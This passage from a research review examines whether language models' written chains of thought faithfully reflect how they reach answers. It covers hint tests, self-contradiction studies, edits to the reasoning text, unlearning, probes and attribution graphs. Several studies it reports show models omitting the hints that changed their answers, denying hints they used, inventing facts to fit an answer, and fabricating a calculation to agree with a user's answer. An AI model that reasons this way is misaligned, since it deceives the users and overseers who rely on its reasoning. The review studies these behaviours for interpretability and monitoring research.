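The absolute rates are less certain than these comparisons. Each preference had only two sides, and 43% to 58% of answers matched it, so some may have matched by chance. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, also gave higher rates than the first for every model.

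An assistant that searches files and messages gets much of its information from tools, so tests that place the hint in the user's message probably overestimate how often it would mention the hints that change its answers.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

People rarely put answer keys into their questions, so experiments with planted hints don't show whether models also hide influences in ordinary use. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions between a model's answers to two plain questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and the reason it gave was typically that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river,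 it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, this time giving the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

They built 4,834 such pairs and had 15 leading models and one base model answer each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points, and that leaning had to favour the wrong answer to the question it got wrong more often. These conditions filter out many cases in which the model didn't know the answer.

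GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). The models often changed their facts to fit the answer, for instance by giving a film different release dates in the two chains of thought. More reasoning didn't always help. With a larger token budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered some questions it had previously declined for lack of information, and invented reasons for its answers.

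These percentages measure something different from the results with hints, which look far worse. R1's 0.37% is a share of all question pairs, while its 39% in Anthropic's test is a share of the answers that a hint had changed. A model that rarely gave in to a bias could therefore have a low percentage on the first measure even if it hid the bias every time.

The contradictions are also weaker evidence about what causes them, because the researchers did not plant a cause. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that different wording might lead a model to recall different facts and reason from them faithfully. They consider rationalisation more likely, because the changes are systematic and the model's hidden states partly encode its leaning before the reasoning begins.

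*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also doesn't use a predefined hint, and instead runs experiments to find what would change a model's choice. Besides reasoning that gives a wrong cause, it finds reasoning that states nothing false but doesn't let a reader predict what the model will do.

### Unfaithful or merely incomplete?

Barez and colleagues conclude from such results that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They require an explanation to state the important causes of the answer and to contain steps that the conclusion depends on. They also ask for sound logic, though they grant that a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad logic. When a model argues for a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, they call its reasoning "actively misleading".

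Barez and colleagues worry that other researchers rely on written reasoning as a true account of the model's computation. They used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it labeled 21.7% of the papers as doing so. Among medical papers, the count was 14 out of 35. Barez and colleagues still support using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but want people to test it before presenting it as an explanation.

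Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They argue that any short account of a computation spread over many parts of a model has to leave things out, but what it includes may still be accurate. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a professor's opinion, metadata or black squares as the hint. The usual hint test flagged at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful.

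They then applied two other metrics to the flagged chains. The first replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. It counted more than 20% of the chains as faithful in many settings, and 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. The second trains the model to forget one written step at a time, then checks whether the answer it gives without reasoning changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, it counted at least half of the chains it could test as faithful. Gemma-3-4b did better on the first metric and worse on the second, so the two metrics also disagree with each other.

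A model can produce these results and still fail a hint test, because both metrics measure whether the content of the reasoning affects the answer. The reasoning can affect the answer without mentioning the professor, like the argument about Jerusalem's trade routes.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. First they kept the original reasoning and added the hint to the prompt, which isolates the hint's direct effect on the answer. Then they removed the hint and inserted the reasoning that the model had written when given the hint. With professor hints, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three models and on all three sets of questions, even though it didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was sometimes larger than the effect through the reasoning and sometimes smaller. A chain of thought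 that omits the hint can therefore help to produce the answer, which is evidence against dismissing all such text as post-hoc rationalisation.

Their third argument uses a new metric called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k chains of thought mentions the hint. Suppose that n sampled chains led to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint. Then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

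where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. For Gemma-3-4b with professor hints, it reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and for metadata and black squares it barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness to professor hints is incompleteness, since the model can mention the hint if it has enough attempts.

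This inference is weak. In a hypothetical case where 4 of 40 chains mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88. A model that leaves out the hint nine times out of ten can therefore score almost as high as Gemma did. The score grows with k whenever some chains mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason. Zaman and Srivastava cite the differences in results between hints as evidence against mere luck, but models that almost never mention metadata would produce the same flat line.

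The judge's errors are another reason to doubt the faithful@k results. When the researchers read the chains themselves, they found that only 36% of those the judge had marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and that the judge had found only 31% of the real mentions. With 16 attempts, one false positive is enough for faithful@k to record a success. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other two metrics on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions, but that check doesn't cover faithful@k.

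The larger models probably don't omit hints for lack of space, since in Anthropic's experiments the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Some models also make false statements about hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while demonstrably using them.

The dispute is partly about what "faithful" means. A chain of thought that omits the hint can count as faithful if an explanation only has to describe some real part of the process. It doesn't count if the explanation has to name the key factors, because the test selects cases in which the hint determined which of two answers the model gave. The second standard is more suitable for explaining why the model chose one answer over another. Barez and colleagues add that even if hint tests overstate the problem, any notable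 amount of unfaithfulness remains a risk.

### What a missing mention tells a reader

If a model rarely mentions the hints that change its answers, a reader can't conclude much from a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hint changes 20 out of 100 answers, and the model mentions it in 5 of those 20 cases and in none of the other 80. Then 95 chains don't mention the hint, but it changed the answer in 15 of them. The lack of a mention lowers the probability that the hint changed the answer only from 20% to about 16%. If the model had mentioned the hint in 18 of the 20 cases, the probability would fall to about 2%.

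A low rate of mentioning the hint doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is false or has no effect on the answer, and a rate of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the model's reasoning is faithful. A high rate doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful either, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may mention the hint and still omit other causes or include steps that played no part in the answer.

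A model's rate of acknowledging one influence does not carry over to another. Young found that Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints about the grading system 96.4% of the time, but professor hints only 24.2% of the time. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a patient's sex or a user's politics, a reader would need the rate for that particular influence to interpret the omission. Researchers can measure that rate only for influences they have thought to test.

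## Does the answer change when the reasoning text is altered?

In hint studies, researchers change the prompt and check whether the reasoning reflects the change. They can also cut, corrupt or replace the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model never used the text, because the model could have repaired an error, found the same information elsewhere in the text, or worked out the answer again from the question.

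### Four ways to alter the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, which averaged four sentences, and altered them in four ways.

In **early answering**, researchers cut the chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model for an answer straight away. If later sentences don't change the answer, the model may have already reached it, and the rest of the text may be post-hoc rationalisation.

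**Adding a mistake** tests for the same thing. A second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%. This was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

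Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether its word choice or punctuation encodes information that a reader would not notice. A model that was not given the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy barely changed, so the exact wording probably did not encode such information.

The **filler** test replaces the whole chain with repeated dots to check whether the extra positions alone make the model more accurate. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets, although DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 benefited from filler in the later experiments described above. Zaman and Srivastava instead use a single set of three dots because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

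Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness and didn't regard any as conclusive. They had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers.

### From a curve to a single score

An early-answering curve plots how often the model's answer matches the one it gives after the full chain against how much of the chain it has received. Lanham and colleagues summarise the curve by the area above it.

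Suppose, with invented numbers, that all chains have four sentences. The answer matches the final one 40% of the time with no reasoning, 50% after one sentence, 60% after two, 80% after three and 100% after all four. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is

¼ × (0.45 + 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.90) = 0.65,

where each number in brackets is the average height of the curve over one quarter of the chain. The area above it is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. A model that always gave its final answer from the start would score 0.

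Real chains differ in length, so Lanham and colleagues calculate the area for each length and average the results, weighting each by how common that length is. If three-sentence chains scored 0.25 and made up 40% of the sample, and the four-sentence chains above made up the rest, the overall score would be 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.31.

The scores varied widely between question sets, five of which appear here.

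| Questions | Early-answering score | Added-mistake score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

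The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three datasets with the lowest scores. LogiQA had the second-highest score, but reasoning improved accuracy on it by only one percentage point, so a high score did not mean that the reasoning helped much.

Accuracy alone explains part of this variation. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so it must have given the same correct answer both times in at least 92% of cases. The reasoning could therefore have changed at most 8% of the answers, so the score could hardly have been high, however the model used the text.

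The same problem affects the study's best-known result, that larger models seemed less faithful. Lanham and colleagues compared models from one family, with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, by how often reasoning changed their answers. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest one. On addition problems, reasoning made less difference when the model was larger or the sums were easier. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, so its answers may change less often only because the questions are easier for it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) therefore examined whether the pattern holds for other families of models.

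### Which steps matter?

Recording only whether the answer changes hides smaller effects, such as a model becoming less sure of the same answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured these effects using logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Their margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest competitor. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and calculated the percentage of the original margin that was lost:

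loss = 100 × (original margin − margin after corruption) / |original margin|.

The loss is 75% if the margin falls from 4 to 1, and −50% if it rises from 4 to 6. Ye and colleagues also divide each margin by the typical spread of the model's scores, but the spread cancels out of the formula.

The experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks. On the word problems of GSM8K, where a corrupted step might read "15 × 2 = 32", Llama and DeepSeek-Coder lost about 96% of their margin and Gemma lost 61%. The models differed more on PrOntoQA, which tests deductions about invented categories, such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus". DeepSeek-Coder lost 84% of its margin and Llama 21%, but Gemma's margin grew by 52%, even though it got 99% of these problems right.

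Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning on PrOntoQA was post-hoc rationalisation and interfered with an answer the model already had. Gemma evidently did not need the intact chain to favour the correct answer. But a 52% increase is large, so the text did affect the output. Some of the increase may have come from removing the later steps, because the test always shortens the chain when it corrupts a step.

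They also looked for the point at which steps stop mattering, which they call the reasoning horizon. They define it as the position, excluding the first step, where corruption causes the greatest average loss, and report that it falls 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. But across the nine combinations of model and task in their table, it ranges from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16, and only three lie between 70% and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps that could stop mattering.

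Where the effect declines near the end, the reason is unclear. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have relied little on the late steps, or that the earlier steps may have already determined the answer. In the second case, the chain as a whole could still have produced the answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to separate these possibilities in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. Some steps contribute only together with earlier ones, so corrupting any of them changes the answer. Other steps provide a second way to reach the answer, as when a model checks its result by another method. Corrupting the check doesn't change the answer while the original calculation is intact, even if the model would have relied on the check had the calculation been corrupted.

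They therefore test each step twice, by slightly changing its numbers and asking for an answer immediately afterwards. One test leaves the preceding steps intact, and the other changes the numbers in those steps too. The score is the average size of the two effects on the probability of the model's final answer:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

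In an invented example, changing a check lowers this probability from 95% to 94% when the earlier calculation is intact, but from 60% to 10% when that calculation is wrong. The score averages the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255, whereas the first test alone would have made the check look almost useless.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, an average change of no more than half a percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. Lanham and colleagues found the opposite trend, but Zhao and colleagues used harder questions and a different measure. Chains usually contained both kinds of step, with decorative steps appearing between steps that had large effects.

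In some decorative steps, a model writes "Wait" and appears to check its work. In one test, Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers before such a check but left the check itself correct. The model sometimes still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. An earlier version of their paper reported that about 12% of the self-checking steps had almost no effect in a Qwen-2.5 model, and 21% in a Nemotron model. Most of the checks had more effect than that, but a reader can't assume that a model relied on a check just because it wrote one.

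The score may underestimate the importance of early steps, because it measures their effect on an answer the model gives immediately. Near the start of a long solution, the model may be unlikely to give its eventual answer whether or not the latest step is correct. Both probabilities are then low and differ little, even if every later step builds on this one. This could help explain why later steps scored higher on average and why most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and can miss some causal routes.

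They also found that Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they deleted up to half of its reasoning steps, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. Its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps first. This shows that a model can get the answer without the low-scoring steps, but it may have needed them to write the remaining steps, since later steps often restate earlier results.

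### Repairs and backup copies

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that altering a chain of thought can change how the model uses it. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The model may be able to do this without written steps, so it was unclear whether it used the steps it wrote.

The researchers wrote 256 chains in a fixed format based on the model's own. For 212 + 345, the steps would be 212 + 300 = 512, then 512 + 40 = 552, then 552 + 5 = 557. Changing the second 512 to 612 should make the model write 652 next if it relies on that number. Across the steps they tested, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average.

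When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after an error, it usually detected the error. They read 60 continuations and sorted them into four groups, and a judge model then classified all 3,072.

| What the model did after the error | 60 read by people | All 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
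| Carried the error through, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |

In the 60 cases that people read, 58 continuations ended with the original answer. Under the added-mistake test, all 58 would count as signs of post-hoc reasoning. Yet in 44 of them, the model openly corrected the error, as a careful person relying on the working would. Kang and colleagues caution that even an open correction is ambiguous, because the model may have checked the faulty step, or it may already have had the right answer and detected that the step didn't lead there.

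The other two ways of recovering are better evidence of rationalisation. A model that has calculated 827 and then reports the correct 427 must have got 427 from somewhere other than its last steps. But this only shows what the model did after the error, and it might have used the steps if nobody had altered them.

Repetition can also hide a model's reliance on its text. Each intermediate sum appears twice in these chains, once as a result and once as the start of the next calculation. The model followed the change 9.4% of the time when only the first copy was altered, 21.1% of the time when only the second was, and every time when both were. The chain also states the final sum twice. The model always gave the original answer when only the second statement was altered, but it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time when both were. A test that changed one number at a time would have missed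 most of this dependence.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the edit changed how the model processed the text. They recorded its attention weights on other sums with unedited chains and imposed those weights on the edited chains. The model then followed the altered second copy 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% without imposed weights. Imposing weights from other edited chains gave only 14.7%, so the increase did not come simply from fixing the weights. This suggests that the model relies less on a number when it doesn't fit the surrounding text, and that it relies more on the same position in unedited chains.

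Imposing attention weights is also an artificial change, and the strongest results come from one small model doing easy sums. Still, these results weaken the usual inference that a model didn't use a reasoning step if its answer stays the same when the step is altered. The same step looked mostly unused or mostly used depending on how the researchers tested it.

### Should the answer depend on the text?

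Editing the chain of thought tests whether the answer depends on it. Ideally, the prompt affects the answer only through the chain of thought (P → C → A). The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that this arrangement is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect the model's thinking.

Written reasoning can be accurate even if altering it doesn't change the answer, because one internal process can produce both. If a question is easy, a model may work out the answer before it starts to write, then describe that work accurately. If it gives the answer without relying on the description, editing the description won't change the answer. A person does much the same when they add two small numbers in their head and then write down how they did it.

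A change in the answer when the reasoning text is altered isn't sufficient to show that the reasoning is faithful, because the answer can depend on the text in a way a reader doesn't see. A model might argue from one reason while encoding another in its choice of words. The reasoning can also be unfaithful without such a code, as the earlier example of the professor's hint and the argument about trade routes showed.

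Nostalgebraist also doubts that a model should always follow its text. In his thought experiment, a machine takes over your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then makes you start the sentence "The language most people speak in Paris is", and you regain control and have to finish it. If you say "French", the experimenter counts you as unfaithful because you contradicted what the machine made you say. To count as faithful, you would have to say "Italian", which you know is false.

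The edited text is also unusual. A capable model would hardly ever write that everyone in France speaks Italian, so its reaction to that sentence may reveal little about how it uses its own reasoning.

A changed answer is also ambiguous. A model may have reached its original answer without using the reasoning text, but still follow an inserted mistake because it tends to rely on whatever text is in its context. The edit then shows that the text can influence the answer, but not that the original text did.

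Despite these objections, it still matters whether the answer depends on the reasoning text, because a model that can reach the same answer without the text can also leave things out of it without losing accuracy. Nostalgebraist expects unfaithful reasoning where training discourages a model from revealing how it reached its answer, and editing the text can help identify tasks where a model could easily hide this.

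### Removing a step from the weights

A model may still recall a fact from its weights after the fact is deleted from the reasoning text. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the fact from the weights. They have a model write a chain of thought and split it into sentences. For each sentence, they briefly train a separate copy of the model to make the sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less probable. The copy then answers the original question without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes for at least one sentence, they count the chain as faithful.

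This method can work where text edits fail. If the model worked out the answer internally and then described its work accurately, editing the description won't change the answer, but removing the knowledge behind it should. The method therefore tests whether the text reports knowledge the model uses, even if the model doesn't read the text afterwards.

The training could also damage the model more generally, so Tutek and colleagues tested the altered copies on 20 other questions from each set. On average, 94.8% to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same. Scores on MMLU exam questions barely changed, for instance from 63.9% to 63.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

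Across four small models and four sets of questions, unlearning a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed a larger share of answers than inserting a mistake into the text did. On school science questions, for example, the larger Llama model changed its answer for 40% of chains after unlearning and 16% after an inserted mistake. But for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, the shares were 22% after unlearning and 50% after an inserted mistake.

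Tutek and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an answer can stay the same even when the chain is faithful. The training may have failed to remove the knowledge, or the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer. They also found that answers changed more often when the training made a sentence less probable, with a correlation of 0.935, and they took this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger training might also disturb related knowledge, and testing on 20 other questions might not reveal this.

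Tutek and colleagues apply the method only where a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, since otherwise the two answers may come from different processes. This excludes the difficult problems where a model most depends on its reasoning text. They also chose factual questions because arithmetic is harder to unlearn.

### Can these tests identify a single unfaithful chain?

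A test that reveals an average tendency can still be unreliable for an individual chain. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assembled more than 1,000 chains from four models, on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, and about a third were unfaithful. Even among the 790 chains that led to a correct answer, the experts labelled 185 as unfaithful.

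Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of predicting these labels. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that a method flags. A perfect method scores 100. The averages below cover all 16 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A model judges the whole chain | 62 |
| Adding a mistake | 45 |
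| Early answering | 41 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
| Random guessing | 32 |

On average, text edits were only modestly better than guessing at judging whether a chain was faithful, and their scores varied widely. On algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before, adding a mistake scored 67 with a Llama model. On biology with GPT-4o-mini, it scored 15, below the 38 for random guessing. Shen and colleagues explain that in questions about facts, the altered step is often peripheral, so the answer stays the same whether or not the chain is faithful.

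The labels are uncertain because the experts could not see how the models reached their answers. They relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps or an explanation that considers only the evidence for one option. They agreed closely with each other, but they could agree about these signs and still be wrong about the model. They put 58% of the chains they labeled unfaithful in a category for reasoning with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, but such a chain could accurately record bad reasoning.

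This probably favours the judge model, which reads the same text and can look for the same signs. Editing the text might expose a plausible rationalisation that the experts had accepted, and the benchmark would count that detection as an error. The scores therefore measure agreement with expert readers more directly than success at finding unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues plan to compare their labels with evidence from the models' hidden states.

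## What do measurements inside the model show?

Editing a chain of thought shows how a model responds to text it might never have written. Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and examine the hidden states that produced it. On easy questions, they can often use these states to predict the answer long before it appears in the text, but it is harder to show that the answer was already fixed at that point. In a few cases, researchers have traced a calculation that differs from the one the model described.

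### Probes, patching and attribution graphs

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use one of the simplest kinds. For questions with two possible answers, they average the hidden states that came before a "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

w = average state before "yes" − average state before "no".

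The probe scores a new hidden state by its cosine similarity to w, and a higher score predicts "yes". A probe can show that the hidden states contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses that information.

**Activation patching** tests whether a model uses the information represented in its internal values. Researchers copy values from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. A model may complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" because it first works out that the state is Texas, or because it has memorised the phrase. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed the values that represented Texas and activated those that had represented California in a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento",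 so it was using the state as an intermediate step.

An **attribution graph** maps which internal values led to a particular output. The units of a feed-forward network are hard to interpret because each usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for these networks that uses 30 million features. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The graph shows how the active features influenced each other and the output, and leaves out those that contributed little. Because the graph describes the replacement, they tested its predictions by suppressing features in Claude itself. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successful ones.

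### Answers that come before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to track the answer through the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the hidden states so far. In early answering, they made the model choose an option at the same points. They also used a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the text so far and name the option the model had settled on, if any. Probes that used a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that learned how much weight to give each position.

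On MMLU exam questions, the probe and the early answers were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, well before the monitor could name an option. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe only on MMLU, which could have lowered its early scores on GPQA-Diamond. But early answering needs no training and showed the same pattern.

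They also compared how quickly each method improved. In a hypothetical example, the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 90% over the chain, and the monitor's rises from 10% to 90%. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.8, so the difference is 0.7. A difference near 0 means that further text raises both accuracies by about the same amount.

| Model and comparison | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
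| DeepSeek-R1, early answers and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, early answers and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, the difference between the text and the hidden states almost disappeared for R1, but about half of it remained for GPT-OSS-120B.

One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before R1 wrote anything, the probe gave one option a probability of over 90%. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On a question about Python, the probe had also reached 90% for one option, but R1 then wrote about a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer at about the same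 time.

Written doubts were a partial guide to shifts in the probe's prediction. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence began at 90% or more and never fell below that. Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these chains, compared with 4.5% in the others. That difference is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, since it describes such moments as occurring "almost exclusively" in chains where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, while GPT-OSS-120B's tended to come before one, but this pattern depended on how many steps the researchers looked ahead.

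Much of the text wasn't needed to reach the answer, even on hard questions. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

A gap between the probe and the monitor doesn't necessarily mean that the text is misleading. The monitor names an option only after the text has settled on one, so it will lag behind the probe whenever the conclusion comes at the end. The probe might also be detecting the correct option, which would predict the final answer well on questions the model usually gets right. The early answers show that the model could already respond correctly, but its answer might still have changed.

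### Is a decodable answer already a decision?

Cox and colleagues looked for the model's answer at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained to reason at length. The questions asked whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed logically, whether a social interaction was acceptable and whether a statement about sports was plausible.

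They report the probe's AUC, the probability that it gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social questions, between 0.81 and 0.96 for sports, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logic. Written reasoning also generally helped most on logic. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the model must have worked out many of those answers while writing.

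To test whether the direction w affects the answer, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every position after the prompt:

new state = old state + α × w.

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". These pushes changed more answers than equally large pushes in an unrelated direction, which changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if they made the model guess between two options.

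The push also changed the reasoning. For one implausible sports statement, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the statement was plausible. In other cases, the model wrote true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues argue that the second pattern is evidence that the model can reach an answer without using its written reasoning.

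However, a model can abandon an answer that a probe decodes almost perfectly. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models could usually give the same answer without the reasoning, but they often followed reasoning that supported a different one, so the answer the probe decoded beforehand was closer to a leaning than a final decision.

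The steering results are inconclusive too. Cox and colleagues also steered the hidden states at the positions where the model wrote its answer, so steering may have changed some answers by acting directly on the final word. They acknowledge this and think w represents a general concept, such as implausibility, that happens to determine the answer to a particular question. *ChainSearch* (2026) cautions that a direction that predicts the outcome well may not be the best one for changing it. In the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, the probe had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

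### Two calculations and their descriptions

Attribution graphs can show how a model reaches an answer as well as when the answer becomes available. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. In the graph, one set of features estimated the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5 from the final digits 6 and 9, and the model combined the two results. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

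This explanation doesn't match the calculation in the graph. But the model gave it when asked a follow-up question, after it had answered without any written reasoning. So the example is evidence that a model can misdescribe a calculation it has already done. It doesn't show that the model would have used the same shortcut if it had written out the carrying first.

In the second case, the model does reason before answering. A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and mentions getting 4 by hand. The model can't calculate such a cosine, but it writes that the cosine is 0.8, multiplies by 5 and confirms the user's answer. The graph shows that the model worked backwards to 0.8 from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 (4 ÷ 5 = 0.8), even though its written reasoning goes from the cosine to the answer.

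When Lindsey and colleagues asked instead for the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, the graph traced the 0.8 to the square root. A reader would see much the same kind of derivation in both cases, and editing the text might not distinguish them either. In the earlier case, if someone changed 0.8 to 0.6 and the model then answered 3, the answer would depend on the text even though the model had made up the original 0.8.

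Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that these mechanisms exist and don't estimate how common they are. Their method treats the model's attention weights as fixed, so they can use the graph to trace the invented cosine to the user's 4, but they can't explain why the model attended to that 4.

### Small models and large ones

Many studies of hidden states use small models, because researchers can download them and run experiments with little compute. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters on the word problems of GSM8K. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. They gave each model the same problem with and without three worked examples, then patched features from the run with examples into the run without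 them.

Patching 20 features usually raised the probability of the correct answer in the larger model, but in the smaller one the effect varied widely and was often negative. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in large enough models.

Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because they patched only the second layer at the final token and, as they acknowledge, didn't trace effects through the reasoning. A worked example can put a model in a state that favours the correct answer, whether or not the text it then writes describes its computation.

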